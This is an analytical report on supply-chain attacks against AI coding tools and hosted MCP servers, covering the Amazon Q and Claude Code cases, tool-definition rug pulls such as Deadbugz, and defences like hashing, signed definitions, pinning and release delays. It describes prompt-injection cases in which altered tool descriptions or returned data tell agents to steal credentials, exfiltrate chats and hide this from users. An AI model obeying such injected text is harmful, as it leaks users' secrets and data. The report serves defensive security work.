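Amazon Q 1.84.0 was AWS's genuine release of altered source code. The malicious Claude Code extension was an altered copy that, according to Cursor, Anthropic did not make. The difference determines what each check could have found:

| Check | Amazon Q Developer 1.84.0 | Claude Code copies on Cursor's marketplace |
|---|---|---|
| Review source changes before release | Could have found the added instruction | Nothing to find in Anthropic's code |
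| Rebuild the extension from its source and compare | Would have reproduced the malicious code | Would have exposed the added code, if the source was available |
| Compare with the vendor's copy on another marketplace | Would probably have matched | Would have shown a different file or no such version |
| Confirm the publisher's name | AWS was the real publisher | The listing carried Anthropic's name |
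| Scan the finished file | Likely to miss an instruction in English | Better chance of finding code that adds a login key |

The most promising check for XZ Utils and LiteLLM, comparing the release with its public source, would have missed the Amazon Q compromise because the malicious code was in the source too. Checking the signature on version 1.84.0 would also have missed it, since AWS's signature would have been genuine. A signature from Anthropic, however, should not have matched the altered Claude Code extension.

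A marketplace that scans extensions only when publishers upload them would also miss files that attackers write directly to its cache. To catch these, it would need to check the files it delivers, for example by regularly comparing them with the originals on Open VSX.

Sharma recommends monitoring what extensions do after installation, and argues that a coding extension that plants SSH keys "should be caught in seconds". Monitoring would suit the Claude Code case, since a coding assistant rarely needs to change who can log in to the machine. It would have been harder to apply to Amazon Q, because coding agents routinely delete files, and a monitor might not have flagged the deletions as an attack until much of the user's data was gone.

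AWS could repair the damage itself by removing the code from its repository, replacing the token and releasing version 1.85.0 through the usual channels. Anthropic could not have solved the problem just by releasing a new version, because attackers who still controlled Cursor's cache could have replaced that version too. Cursor first had to take its marketplace offline and rebuild it.

If a suspicious customer had sent the file to its supposed maker, AWS would have recognised version 1.84.0 as its own release, while Anthropic could have said at once that the file was not the one it had published.

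## Hosted tool servers that change after approval

The malicious versions of Amazon Q and Claude Code were files that developers downloaded, so researchers could analyze them afterwards. But customers of a hosted MCP server can inspect only the tool definitions and call results it sends them.

### What the specification asks of clients

Suppose the hypothetical software company's agent looks up customers with find_customer, a tool on a remote MCP server. The table follows a session under the current specification, based on Model Context Protocol's page on tools and its *Caching* (2026). In these documents, "must" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation.

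| Step | What the specification asks for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The client requests the tool list | The server must return its current tools and a period for which the list counts as fresh | How long that period is |
| The definitions enter the model's context | The client should make clear which tools the model can use | Whether the user sees the full descriptions |
| The agent calls a tool | A person should be able to refuse; the client should show the inputs and ask for confirmation of sensitive operations | Whether anyone approves the definition itself |
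| The server changes its list | The server should notify clients that have subscribed to such notices | Whether the client compares the lists or tells the user |

The page on tools treats approval as applying to individual calls. It doesn't require anyone to approve a tool's definition, so it has no rule about asking again when that definition changes. Many clients ask for approval once, when the user adds a server, but each client's maker decides what that approval covers.

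A server can also change its tool list without announcing it. Since the July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol, clients get change notices only if they opt in, according to the protocol's changelog. A client that hasn't subscribed gets the new definitions when it next fetches the list, and it is not required to keep the old ones for comparison.

How soon that happens depends partly on how long the server sets its list to count as fresh, which is five minutes in the specification's example. According to Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*, the official Python client stores a list for that period by default and does not contact the server again until it ends. This can delay both a malicious change and its repair. The specification sets no upper limit, so an intruder could publish a harmful definition with a period of several days, and clients might go on using it after the provider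 had cleaned its server. If the server marks the list as public, a shared gateway may give the stored copy to every user. The provider can send a notice that makes stored copies stale at once, but only subscribed clients will receive it.

### Changes to the definition, the code and the data

A client can detect a changed definition by storing its hash, a short value computed from the text. Even a one-character edit produces a different hash. In this example, the client hashes the name, description and input format of find_customer at approval, producing hash A.

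| What changes | Example | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, at approval | The description is "Finds a customer by email address", and the only input is an email address | A |
| The definition | The description also asks for a summary of the user's recent conversation, and the input format gains a field for it | B |
| The code behind the definition | The server also sends a copy of each lookup to an outsider | A |
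| The data it returns | The customer's record contains a sentence telling the agent to email out the whole customer list | A |

The changed definition makes the agent hand over information that the tool never needed before. A client that compares hashes of the tool's definition will detect the change before the agent makes another call.

The changed code misuses information that the tool legitimately receives. The request and the answer look the same as before, so the hash cannot detect the change. The extra recipient in postmark-mcp was this type of change, although that package's customers at least had the code on their own machines. The specification allows a server to interrupt a call to ask the user for more information, and gives a GitHub username as an example. A hosted server could also start doing this without mentioning it in the tool definition.

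The harmful data arrives as an ordinary result. The provider may not have been compromised, since a customer could have typed the sentence into a contact form. The specification recommends that clients check structured results against the server's declared output format. This would catch a missing field but not a harmful sentence in a text field.

The client should hash the whole tool definition, including any title, output format and labels such as the read-only claim. A hash of only the name, description and input format would stay the same if a tool was newly labeled read-only, which would be dangerous in a client that skips confirmation for such tools. The client should put the fields in a fixed order before hashing so that a harmless rearrangement doesn't raise an alarm.

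Checking only the tool's name is even weaker. Requests to hosted servers now carry that name in a header, and Model Context Protocol (2026) promotes this as a way for gateways to authorise calls without reading the rest of the message. A rule that allows find_customer still allows it after all three changes.

### Tests of the attack

In April 2025, the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack that relied on changing a tool's description (summarised in Fogel, 2026, *Deadbugz*). A server offered an innocuous tool, which *MCPGuard* (2025) identifies as a fact of the day. The server later replaced the tool's description with instructions that made the agent send the user's WhatsApp history to an attacker through a separate, trusted WhatsApp server. *MCPGuard* calls this a "notable real-world example", but it was a researchers' demonstration, which showed that the attack was possible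 but did not establish how often it would succeed.

In *Beyond the Protocol*, Song, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested several stages of such an attack. They uploaded a test server to three sites that list MCP servers (Smithery, MCP.so and Glama), and all three accepted it. They conclude that the sites' checks are inadequate. But for ethical reasons the server contained no working malicious function, and its documentation disclosed this. A careful reviewer might have accepted it for that reason, so the test doesn't show that the sites would have missed a real attack.

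The team then asked 20 people to choose servers on a simulated listing site with four malicious servers and eight harmless ones. The participants consistently struggled to tell the two kinds apart, and the interviews suggested that fatigue with security alerts was one of the problems.

Finally, the researchers made 30 attempts at each of three types of attack against five leading models. The attacks succeeded about 66% of the time on average, and the models' refusal rates were typically below 23%. Song and colleagues left out rug pulls because, once the deception is in place, they work like the attacks already tested. That is reasonable for predicting what a model will do with a harmful description, but it leaves untested whether a client or user would notice that the description had changed, which is the main question for a provider that has already passed onboarding. The models date from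 2025, and newer ones may respond differently.

### Deadbugz: a change after three calls

On 12 August 2026, the security company Pillar Security reported a campaign it named Deadbugz. The attacker ran a hosted MCP server called productivity-suite, with one tool that formatted text and another that summarised it. Fogel, who wrote the report, found that both tools worked normally. But after a client made three tool calls, the server changed the tool definitions it returned. The new definitions contained instructions for the agent to search the user's machine for SSH keys, AWS credentials and other secrets, and to hide this from the user.

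The delay was measured in calls, and an agent could reach the threshold within a minute. But a hurried reviewer who tried each of the two tools once would have made only two calls and seen nothing wrong. A reviewer who made a dozen calls and then requested the tool list again would have received the malicious version, but another attacker could easily set a higher threshold.

The server kept a separate count for each client. Under the current specification, a server must not change its tool list as a side effect of other requests on a connection. A malicious server can ignore this rule, but testers can check for violations by requesting the list over a new connection and a well-used one, with the same credentials, and treating any difference as suspicious. The credentials need to match because a server may legitimately offer different tools to users with different permissions. An attacker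 could use that exception to show harmful definitions to only one customer.

Comparing hashes before and after the third call would have exposed the changed definitions. But the server also changed its prompts, which are ready-made instructions an MCP server can offer alongside its tools. A client that hashed only the tools would miss an attack that altered only the prompts.

Productivity-suite was hostile from the start, not a trusted provider that was later compromised. Its public source code already contained the three-call trigger, so a reviewer could have found it there, though customers cannot be certain that a hosted server runs the code its operator publishes. An intruder at an honest provider could use the same trigger, and staff who investigated a complaint with a few test calls would see the normal definitions.

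The campaign seems to have had little success. A single GitHub account proposed adding the server, or related files, to 23 unrelated projects within 74 minutes on 10 August. Seventeen of the proposals pointed to the hosted server, four pointed to a hidden file on the user's machine, and two were for directories or listings. When Fogel reviewed them, 19 were closed, four were still open, and none had been merged through GitHub's usual process. The report doesn't identify any victims.

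### What an approval is tied to

Fogel recommends that clients record a fingerprint of each tool definition at approval, show the user any change, and ask for approval again before the changed tool can influence sensitive actions. This requires tying the approval to the tool's contents. A flaw in Cursor, which the security company Check Point published in August 2025, shows what can happen when a client doesn't do that.

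Cursor read its MCP settings from a file that a team could share through its code repository. Each entry had a name and, for a local server, the command that started it. Cursor asked the user to approve each new entry but recorded only its name. Anyone who could edit the shared file could get a harmless command approved and later replace it. Cursor would then run the new command without asking each time the user opened the project. Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July, and Cursor fixed it in version 1.3 on 29 July. Since then, Cursor has asked for approval again whenever an entry changes.

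This fix suits local servers, because the entry contains the command that Cursor will run. For a remote server, the entry contains little more than an address. The operator can rewrite every tool definition and all the code behind it without changing the entry, so a client that relied only on Cursor's fix would not detect the change.

Shen and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that current MCP clients do not alert users when a tool's definition changes. Their claim is general and clients update often, so a particular client may do better today. A customer can test a client by approving a small test server and then editing a tool's description.

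A client that asks for approval again may still not show users enough to decide. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that Cline, a coding assistant, and Claude's command-line version display tool descriptions during setup, but that important information becomes harder to see once the tools are running. In Cline and Claude Desktop, the approval window contains all the inputs to a call, but users have to scroll sideways to read long ones. An attacker could put stolen text at the far end of a long input. When a tool's definition changes, clients would help users more by showing the old and new descriptions together with the differences marked.

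### How often tools change

Asking people to approve a tool again after it changes is useful only if they read the requests, and they are unlikely to read them if harmless changes are frequent. The available measurements suggest that changes are common, but they don't include counts of changes to definitions on live servers.

*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) collected every entry in the official MCP registry in August 2026. Of 21,643 servers, 8,900 had published more than one version. Among these, 51.1% had changed their description, packages or endpoints between versions. The study classes 40.6% as having changed silently, meaning that the names stayed the same while a description or destination changed. The word "silently" can mislead, since anyone could read the new description in the registry, and most of these changes may have been ordinary editing.

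In 370 cases (4.2%), a server's endpoint moved to a different host while its registry name stayed the same. Kraishan considers this the closest visible equivalent of a rug pull, but a developer who switches hosting companies would produce the same record. Clients look up the name when they install a server, so existing customers may stay connected to the old address and rely on a host that the developer no longer uses.

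Servers with silent changes had nearly three times the odds of a serious security finding. This is weak evidence that the changes were malicious, because the findings came from an automated scanner and only 56% of those in a hand-checked sample were real.

The registry does not store tool definitions, so the census could not measure how often they change. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026), which followed registry descriptions for 89 days, has the same limitation. It notes that nobody has measured how often live tools would need a new scan.

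The best evidence about live behaviour comes from a small study. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sent the same requests to 16 published MCP servers eleven times over eleven weeks. Seven of the 59 tools, or about 12%, departed from their recorded responses even though the researchers had pinned the servers' versions. Three of the seven changed after the researchers reinstalled the same versions, perhaps because the reinstallation brought in newer dependencies. The study shows that a server's behaviour can change while its version number stays the same, though it does not suggest that any of these changes was an attack.

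### Signed definitions

*ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes an Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, which adds signatures and version numbers to MCP's tool definitions. The provider signs each definition with a private key that only it should hold, and the client checks the signature with the matching public key. The signed text includes the tool's description, input and output formats, version number and required permissions.

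When the user approves a tool, the client stores its version number and a hash of its definition. It compares them with each definition it receives later:

| Definition the client receives | Client's response |
|---|---|
| The signature is missing or invalid | Hide or block the tool, or warn the user |
| Same version, same hash | Continue under the existing approval |
| Same version, different hash | Record possible tampering and ask for approval again |
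| Newer version | Ask for approval again |
| Older version | Allow, warn or block, according to the organisation's policy |

This would fill the main gap in the specification, because the old approval would no longer cover a changed definition. The evidence for ETDI is limited. Its published code is intended to demonstrate that the design is feasible, but does not show how many renewed requests an organisation's staff would face or how often they would approve a harmful one.

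A signature proves that someone with the provider's key signed the definition. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who steals the private key can forge valid signatures. A malicious insider doesn't need to steal it. In either case, the client would verify the harmful definition and present it as a new version from a trusted provider. The user could still refuse it, but the valid signature might make that less likely.

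ETDI also has difficulty detecting changes to the code behind a tool's definition, including the change in its own example of the danger. In that example, a wallpaper tool keeps its name and version number while its operator changes the server's code to search the user's documents and upload some of them. To detect such changes, ETDI suggests adding a hash of the tool's interface contract, a document that describes which requests the server accepts and what it returns. But a secret upload need not change that document. The provider also supplies the hash, so a dishonest provider could keep sending the old value.

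### Testing what a server does

Chen and colleagues instead compare the server's answers over time. At onboarding, the customer sends the tool a large set of test requests and records the responses. Later, the client repeats a secret random selection of those requests. It ignores details that normally vary, such as timestamps, and refuses the tool if the new answers differ too much from the recorded ones.

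In experiments, an exact comparison of 64 responses was enough to reject every deliberately altered tool whose changes the test requests could reveal. It also accepted every unaltered tool. But two altered tools always passed because no test request triggered the difference. Adding the checks to a working agent reduced the number of tasks corrupted by altered tools from 15 of 16 to 9. The agent's measured success rate was the same with and without the checks, so an organisation that monitored only task completion would not have noticed the corruption.

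A rare change is hard to find this way. If a compromised server behaves differently on one request in a hundred, the chance that 64 random requests all miss it is 0.99^64, or about 53%. An attacker who knows what data is valuable could make the change rarer still, for example by altering only the answers about one customer.

The method also cannot detect data theft that doesn't change a tool's answers. The server that copies each find_customer lookup to an outsider would pass every test. Deadbugz would pass too, because its formatting and summarising tools continued to return normal text. However, the test requests would have taken the client past the three-call limit and made the changed definitions visible to a hash check. Repeating a lookup is harmless, but other test requests can have side effects, such as sending an email again.

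### Smithery: one host for many servers

A provider that protects its own accounts and code can still lose control of its server if someone else hosts it. Smithery, one of the three listing sites in the study by Song and colleagues, also builds and hosts MCP servers for developers. In October 2025, the security company GitGuardian disclosed that a flaw in this service had put more than 3,000 hosted servers at risk.

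Developers gave Smithery a configuration file that specified which folder to build. Smithery did not check that the folder was inside the developer's own project, so GitGuardian's researchers could read files on the build machine. One file contained an access token for Fly.io, the cloud company that hosted Smithery's customers' servers. The token had far more authority than the build needed, and the researchers could have used it to run their own code on the hosted servers and collect the API keys that users sent to them.

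GitGuardian reported the flaw in June 2025, and Smithery fixed it within days. GitGuardian found no evidence that anyone had exploited it, so the case is evidence of how much one host's mistake could have exposed, not of harm to 3,000 providers or their customers.

An attacker with that token could have evaded hash checks by changing the code behind the tools and leaving their definitions unchanged. If developers kept their signing keys away from Smithery, ETDI would have given some protection against altered definitions, because the attacker could not have signed them. It would not have stopped the theft of API keys, which users sent to the servers in normal use.

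As in the Cursor case, vetting the developers would not have revealed the weakness. A customer who approved ten servers from ten developers could have depended on the same build machine for all of them. To find this out, the reviewer would have had to ask where each server ran as well as who wrote it.

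## Why a good record hides a compromise

Customers often judge a tool they already use by its name, its publisher and whether it still works. In the main cases so far, the attack left most of these unchanged.

| Case | What changed | What stayed the same | Who noticed, and by what sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| postmark-mcp | One line that copied outgoing mail | Name, developer's account, function, permission to send mail | Koi, whose software flagged a change in behaviour |
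| Salesloft Drift | Who was using the access tokens | Name, software, function, access to customers' records | Salesloft, which said only that it had detected a security issue |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Added code that stole credentials | Name, PyPI project, access to the user's machine | A user whose computer ran out of memory |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Added code that stole credentials | Name, PyPI account, function, access to the user's machine | Several security companies, from malicious code in the new release |
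| Amazon Q Developer | An added instruction to delete files and cloud resources | Name, publisher, release process, editor permissions | 404 Media broke the story, with an account from the person who claimed responsibility |
| Claude Code on Cursor's marketplace | Added code that installed a login key | Listing name, apparent function, editor permissions | Phorion, from code added to one file |

Only the LiteLLM attack was discovered through a customer's ordinary use of the tool, and that happened because the malware had a bug. Salesloft announced its discovery on 20 August 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Data Theft Campaign Targets Salesforce via Salesloft App*, but added little until Google published its report six days later. Serhii Nikolaichuk, who drafts internet standards for verifying remote computers, says of the similar risk from MCP servers that "the compromise does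 not look like a breach" (quoted in Williams, 2026, *The AI supply chain*).

### What a clean release is evidence of

If a tool's first fifteen releases were harmless, they are good evidence about whoever controlled the tool at the time. But if a thief then steals the publishing credential and publishes the sixteenth, the earlier releases are no evidence of what the thief will do. In the Drift case, the intruder used stolen tokens and left the software unchanged, so the attack involved no new release.

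The postmark-mcp case is slightly different because the same developer apparently controlled every version. His record covered his conduct before he added the harmful line of code.

Even if nobody takes over the tool, a clean record is limited evidence that the next release will be safe. After n harmless releases, a formula called the rule of succession puts the chance that the next one is harmful at 1/(n + 2). That is 1/17, or about 6%, after fifteen releases, about 1% after 100, and about 0.1% after 1,000.

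The rule assumes that the provider has a fixed but unknown rate of harmful releases and that, before the first release, every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. Each clean release makes the high rates less plausible. The result, 1/17 or about 6%, is the average of all the possible rates, weighted by how plausible they are after fifteen clean releases. The starting assumption is very pessimistic because it gives any provider's first release a 50% chance of being harmful. For an ordinary provider, 6% is therefore probably far too high.

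The assumption of a fixed rate causes the opposite problem, because it leaves out the possibility of a takeover. A better estimate has two parts:

chance that the next release is harmful = c × a + (1 − c) × h

Here c is the chance that an attacker now controls the tool, a is the chance that such an attacker makes the next release harmful, and h is the chance that the original provider does. Assume that c is 0.5% and a is 80%. If h is 1%, the total chance of a harmful release is about 1.4%. A long clean record might reduce h almost to zero, but the total would still be at least 0.4%, because the provider's past honesty does not affect c × a.

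Customers can still learn something about c from a provider's record. A provider that has kept control of its credentials for ten years probably protects them better than average. But the length of time matters more than the number of releases, and the clean versions of postmark-mcp came out over about two days. A record also includes only the compromises that somebody has discovered. Salesloft's record would have looked clean for months while the intruder was inside its systems.

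Automated ratings have the same weakness. depscope's *agent-framework* rates version 1.11.0 of Microsoft's package "safe to use" and gives it full marks for security, maintenance and maturity. That may well have been accurate for that version, but a malicious release under the same name would inherit the package's history and have no known vulnerabilities until somebody examined it.

### Why staff dismiss alerts about trusted providers

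A good record also changes how people should interpret a warning. Suppose a detector flags 90% of harmful releases and 1% of harmless ones. The table shows the results for 100,000 releases from trusted providers and 100,000 from unknown ones. All the rates are assumptions.

| | Trusted providers | Unknown providers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of releases that are harmful | 0.1% | 5% |
| Harmful releases | 100 | 5,000 |
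| Harmful releases flagged | 90 | 4,500 |
| Harmless releases flagged | 999 | 950 |
| Chance that an alert is right | 90 ÷ 1,089, or about 8% | 4,500 ÷ 5,450, or about 83% |

The detector works equally well for both groups. Its alerts about trusted providers are less reliable because nearly all of their releases are harmless, so even a 1% error rate produces far more false alarms than real detections. An employee who dismisses such an alert because the provider has always been reliable will be right roughly eleven times out of twelve.

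Dismissing the alert can still be a bad decision. Suppose an investigation costs $500 and always exposes a harmful release, while installing a harmful release costs the organisation $500,000. If there is about an 8% chance that the release is harmful, the expected cost of ignoring the alert is roughly $41,000, more than 80 times the cost of investigating.

This result depends heavily on the assumed rate of 0.1%, and the cases don't show what the true rate is. If only one trusted release in 100,000 were harmful, an alert would be correct about 0.09% of the time. The expected cost of ignoring it would then be about $450, slightly less than the cost of the investigation. To justify investigating, an organisation would need a cheaper way to examine alerts or a detector with fewer false alarms.

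An employee can quickly check an alert by looking for a matching release on GitHub. StepSecurity found none for any of the three malicious versions of durabletask, the other Microsoft package that attackers compromised in 2026. Researchers noticed the same sign in the LiteLLM and Agent Framework attacks. If we assume that 90% of harmful versions and 5% of harmless ones lack a matching release, and that this is unrelated to the detector's errors, finding no match would raise the chance that the alert was right from 8% to about 62%.

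If false alarms get staff into the habit of dismissing half of all alerts about trusted providers, the organisation will act on only 45% of those providers' harmful releases, even though the detector flags 90%.

### Many providers and shared suppliers

An organisation with many providers faces a substantial risk that at least one will be compromised, even if each is unlikely to be. If it has 40 providers, each with an independent 1% chance of compromise in a year, the chance that all 40 stay safe that year is 0.99^40, or about 67%. The chance of at least one compromise is therefore about 33% in one year and about 55% over two.

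Compromises at different providers are probably not independent, because providers often use the same suppliers. In an extreme case, the whole 1% risk could come from one build tool that all 40 providers use, so an attacker who compromised it would reach them all.

| In one year | 40 independent providers | 40 providers with one shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of compromised providers | 0.4 | 0.4 |
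| Chance of at least one compromise | 33% | 1% |
| Chance of five or more compromises | About 0.005% | 1% |

With the shared tool, the organisation would have fewer bad years, but in a bad year it would lose all 40 providers at once. A plan that relies on switching to another approved provider could then fail. If the tool's 1% risk came on top of each provider's own 1%, the chance of at least one compromise would instead rise slightly, to about 34%.

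Real providers fall between these extremes. Datadog Security Labs traces the TeamPCP campaign through Trivy, Checkmarx and npm. An organisation that used several of the affected products could have faced several compromises within about a week.

One provider's compromise can also cause another's, even if they share no supplier. On 11 May 2026, attackers stole credentials through TanStack, a family of JavaScript packages. According to SANS Internet Storm Center, they used those credentials on 18 May to publish a malicious version of Nx Console, a Visual Studio Code extension, and breached GitHub through it. A customer who learned of the TanStack attack on the first day therefore had reason to worry about other providers, including some with excellent records.

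### Automatic updates and approved lists

Organisations often turn past trust into a standing rule. A common example is a setting that accepts any future version of a package. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* breaks down the settings of the 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM in March:

| Version of LiteLLM the package accepts | Packages | Could receive the malicious versions? |
|---|---|---|
| Any version | 283 | Yes |
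| Any version above a minimum | 1,388 | Yes |
| Versions up to a limit that was too high | 383 | Yes |
| Versions up to a limit below 1.82 | 74 | No |
| One safe version only | 209 | No |

Developers usually set a minimum version to get a feature or a bug fix. That setting also accepts every later release, whoever publishes it. In the 46 minutes that FutureSearch measured, people and build systems downloaded the malicious version 1.82.8 about six times as often as any safe version.

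Human approval may not help if the approver relies on the same record. *Microsoft Agent Framework repository update* (Taylor, 2026) lists merging an automated update as one way customers could have received the malicious releases. Because Agent Framework still worked, the developer would have correctly observed that the new version came from Microsoft's account and had no apparent faults.

An allowlist names the providers, packages or addresses that a system accepts, and its value depends on what it lists. Visual Studio Code's two-hour delay, for example, exempts publishers that Microsoft trusts, so a malicious version released with one of their stolen credentials would skip the delay. GitHub is one of these publishers, and the breach in May shows that a trusted company can lose control of its systems.

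In the Drift case, Okta's list of approved network addresses blocked a request that carried a genuine token. A list of approved applications would have let the request through, because Drift was approved. An intruder who sent requests from Drift's own servers might still have passed the address check.

### What a periodic review can find

Many organisations repeat their onboarding checks at set intervals, often yearly. A review can reveal an attack only once the attack has begun, and many attacks are brief. The table shows the chance that a yearly review on a random date would fall within each period.

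| Period | Length | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion at Salesloft, from first access to the date it ended | 167 days | 46% |
| Theft from Drift customers' Salesforce accounts | About 10 days | 3% |
| Malicious LiteLLM versions available in March, before quarantine | 2 hours 32 minutes | 0.03% |
| Malicious Agent Framework versions available | About 39 minutes | 0.007% |

Reviewing LiteLLM or Agent Framework every month would hardly have improved these odds. A review of Salesloft every three months would certainly have fallen within the intrusion, but it would probably not have detected the intruder. The company apparently did not know about the intruder, so it could truthfully have told a reviewer that it knew of no incidents. A reviewer with access to Salesloft's GitHub account might have noticed the guest user the intruder added, but customers rarely get such access.

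Periodic reviews are better at finding lasting conditions. A reviewer can discover that a provider has a new owner, as polyfill.io did, or that a chatbot can read more records than it needs. The reviewer can also cancel access for products that nobody uses any more. Unused access may have mattered in the Drift case, where Mandiant was checking whether one victim was a former customer.

Some events justify a review before the next scheduled date. After the Drift theft, Cloudflare disconnected every outside service from its Salesforce account and onboarded each one again, with new credentials and stricter controls. It also began replacing those credentials every week. It would have been harder for Cloudflare to act on an early warning. When Salesloft published its first notice on 20 August, Cloudflare says it had no indication that the notice might concern its own systems.

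### Monitoring that treats an attack as normal

Some security products record a provider's usual activity as a baseline and raise an alert when later activity departs from it. They can detect a sudden change in a provider that was honest when the recording began. But if a customer first installed postmark-mcp after the harmful line appeared, every email in the baseline would have had the extra recipient, and the product would have treated blind copies to giftshop.club as normal.

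A monitor whose baseline keeps updating can also miss a gradual change. Suppose it compares the amount of data a provider exports each day with the previous day's total and raises an alert if the amount rises by 20%. An increase of 10% a day would never trigger an alert, but after 30 days the provider would be exporting about 17 times as much as at the start. Also comparing each day's total with a fixed limit would catch this.

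The label on the traffic can mislead too. The Agent Framework malware sent data labeled "telemetry", the usual term for information a program reports to its maker, under the name "runtime-diagnostics/1", according to IT-Administrator. An analyst who expected Microsoft's software to send such reports might have ignored the traffic. The destination was a better clue, since a Microsoft package has little reason to send data to webhook.site.

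### Why attackers seek out trusted providers

A good record is valuable to an attacker because it brings users who will install the next release without much thought. An attacker who created a new package would first have to persuade people to install it. durabletask had more than 400,000 downloads a month when attackers compromised it, according to StepSecurity. In the same month, attackers put malicious code into a package from Mistral AI, a developer of AI models, Tom's Hardware (2026) reports.

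These examples show that a provider's chance of compromise depends partly on how much an attacker could gain, so customers should not treat it as a fixed property of the provider. They do not show that a trusted provider is more likely to be compromised than an unknown one, because attacks on well-known companies get more attention from researchers and journalists and so are easier to find. Large companies may also have better defences.

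### The value of a good reputation

Reputation is still useful to customers despite these cases. Most malware on PyPI arrives in new packages, so a customer who installs only established ones avoids most of it, but also excludes many honest new developers. Examining the new packages instead is impractical because users create about 700 to 800 projects a day, according to PyPI.

Established providers are also more likely to help after an attack. LiteLLM's maintainers confirmed that they had replaced their GitHub, Docker and PyPI keys about four and a half hours after the first malicious upload, according to Snyk's timeline. BerriAI's *Security Update* reports that they published a clean version through a rebuilt release process six days after the attack. By contrast, the developer of postmark-mcp deleted his package and did not warn his users.

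An established provider's response to a compromise can still be incomplete. BerriAI never cancelled a key, and StepSecurity found that someone had misused the durabletask contributor's account again in June.

The fastest detections came more from outsiders than from the providers. Security companies reported the malicious Agent Framework releases, and PyPI received 13 reports from users about LiteLLM. Reports from a group of trusted researchers triggered an automatic quarantine of the malicious Telnyx package, but not until 3 hours and 42 minutes after the upload. More people watch a popular package, which helps customers even if the provider is slow to notice a compromise.

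A malicious release of a popular package also reaches more people before anyone stops it. The malicious LiteLLM versions had about 70 times as many downloads in a few hours as postmark-mcp had in its whole existence.

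## Checks on an update before it is accepted

A customer that installs packages or extensions can decide which versions to install and when. Some checks only require changing settings, while others work only if the provider or the registry publishes the necessary information.

### Pinning a version or a file

Pinning a package by version makes the installer accept only the named release, such as agent-framework 1.26.0. A lock file does the same for every dependency, which matters because many people received LiteLLM through another package. The installer can usually write the lock file, so setup takes little effort. However, the customer stops getting bug fixes until somebody changes the pin.

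Pinning a version number does not guarantee that its files stay the same, though. One release on PyPI can contain several files, for different operating systems and versions of Python. Until July 2026, someone with a stolen publishing credential could add a malicious file to a release that was years old, and a customer who had pinned that version might have installed it. PyPI now rejects files uploaded more than 14 days after a release first appeared, according to Help Net Security's *PyPI makes release attestations easier to find with new security tab* (2026). Nobody is known to have exploited the gap, according to the PyPI notice reproduced in Willison (2026), but attackers did exploit a similar one when they moved trivy-action's version tags.

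Pinning by hash closes this gap because the lock file records the cryptographic hash of each approved file, and the installer rejects any file whose hash differs. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook says this stops tampering in transit, in caches and on mirrors, but would not have caught the LiteLLM attack because the malicious version was a legitimate upload. That is true for a customer who generated new hashes that morning, since the tool would have recorded the malicious file as approved, but a customer who kept an existing lock file would have stayed on the older, clean version.

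A pin can also keep a harmful version in place. In September 2026, attackers published a malicious release, version 0.2.21, of dforge-mcp, an MCP server package on npm. The security company CloudSEK advised treating any lock file that pins this version as a sign of exposure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*.

### Internal mirrors

After the Agent Framework attack, Eric Paulsen of Coder told Help Net Security that organisations should install packages from an internal mirror of approved versions. The organisation runs its own package server, points every developer's machine and build job at it, and adds a version only after someone has approved it. Each approval decision then applies to all projects, including those whose developers forgot to pin package versions.

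The main drawback is the work of approving packages. Bloom Security estimates that AI agents install close to 350 packages a month on a developer's machine, not counting dependencies (Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026)). That is about 16 per working day. Many will be repeats, but a busy team may be tempted to let the mirror copy packages from the public registry without approval. The mirror would then be only a cache and would not protect against a new malicious release.

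GitHub, which owns npm, now sells a partly automated alternative. Its firewall checks each npm package against the organisation's policy before installation and can block known malware and very new versions, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub's npm package firewall can block brand-new versions before they install* (2026). Developers turn it on by pointing npm at the firewall, so an organisation has to make sure its agents' machines use it too.

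### Release delays

A release delay blocks a new version until it has been public for a set time. Some installers can enforce the delay, and a mirror or firewall can enforce it for a whole organisation. The delay gives other people time to find a problem, but it doesn't check the file itself. The table compares two delays with how long each harmful release was available before its removal or the first public warning.

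| Case | Time available | With a 24-hour delay | With a 7-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Framework | About 39 minutes | Never installable | Never installable |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 2 hours 32 minutes | Never installable | Never installable |
| Claude Code on Cursor's marketplace | Just over 11 hours | Never installable, if the clock starts when the altered copy appears | The same |
| Amazon Q Developer | About 6 days | Installable for about 5 days | Not installable before AWS's first notice |
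| postmark-mcp | About 8 days | Installable for about 7 days | Installable for about 1 day |

A one-day delay would have stopped the attacks that used conventional malware. A seven-day delay would have narrowly failed against postmark-mcp, because the harmful version released on 17 September would have become installable on the 24th, one day before Koi published its warning. Neither delay would have stopped the XZ Utils attack, because the first backdoored version was public for at least four weeks before the backdoor was discovered.

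The Claude Code result depends on how the marketplace dates a file. If an altered copy in Cursor's cache kept the date of the genuine release, a rule that delays new releases might have treated the copy as older than it was. GitHub told Help Net Security that its firewall takes release dates from the package's metadata and relies on the package manager for their accuracy.

Default delays on new releases vary widely. If PyPI had used Visual Studio Code's two-hour delay, it would have blocked the whole Agent Framework attack, but the first malicious LiteLLM version would still have been installable for its last 32 minutes. GitHub says its update bot, Dependabot, has by default waited three days before proposing an update since July 2026. That delay does not apply to a build system that fetches the newest version by itself. Some bots proposed the malicious Agent Framework releases within six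 minutes in November, so their users had either chosen a different bot or turned the delay off.

### If everyone waits

Delaying updates might stop working if every customer did it. Nobody would install a new version on the first day, so nobody would notice if it was harmful, and everyone would install it together when the delay ended.

The LiteLLM case supports this objection, because the user whose computer crashed would not have installed the package that day if he had been waiting too. The XZ Utils case supports it more strongly, because an engineer found that backdoor by investigating slow logins on a system already running it.

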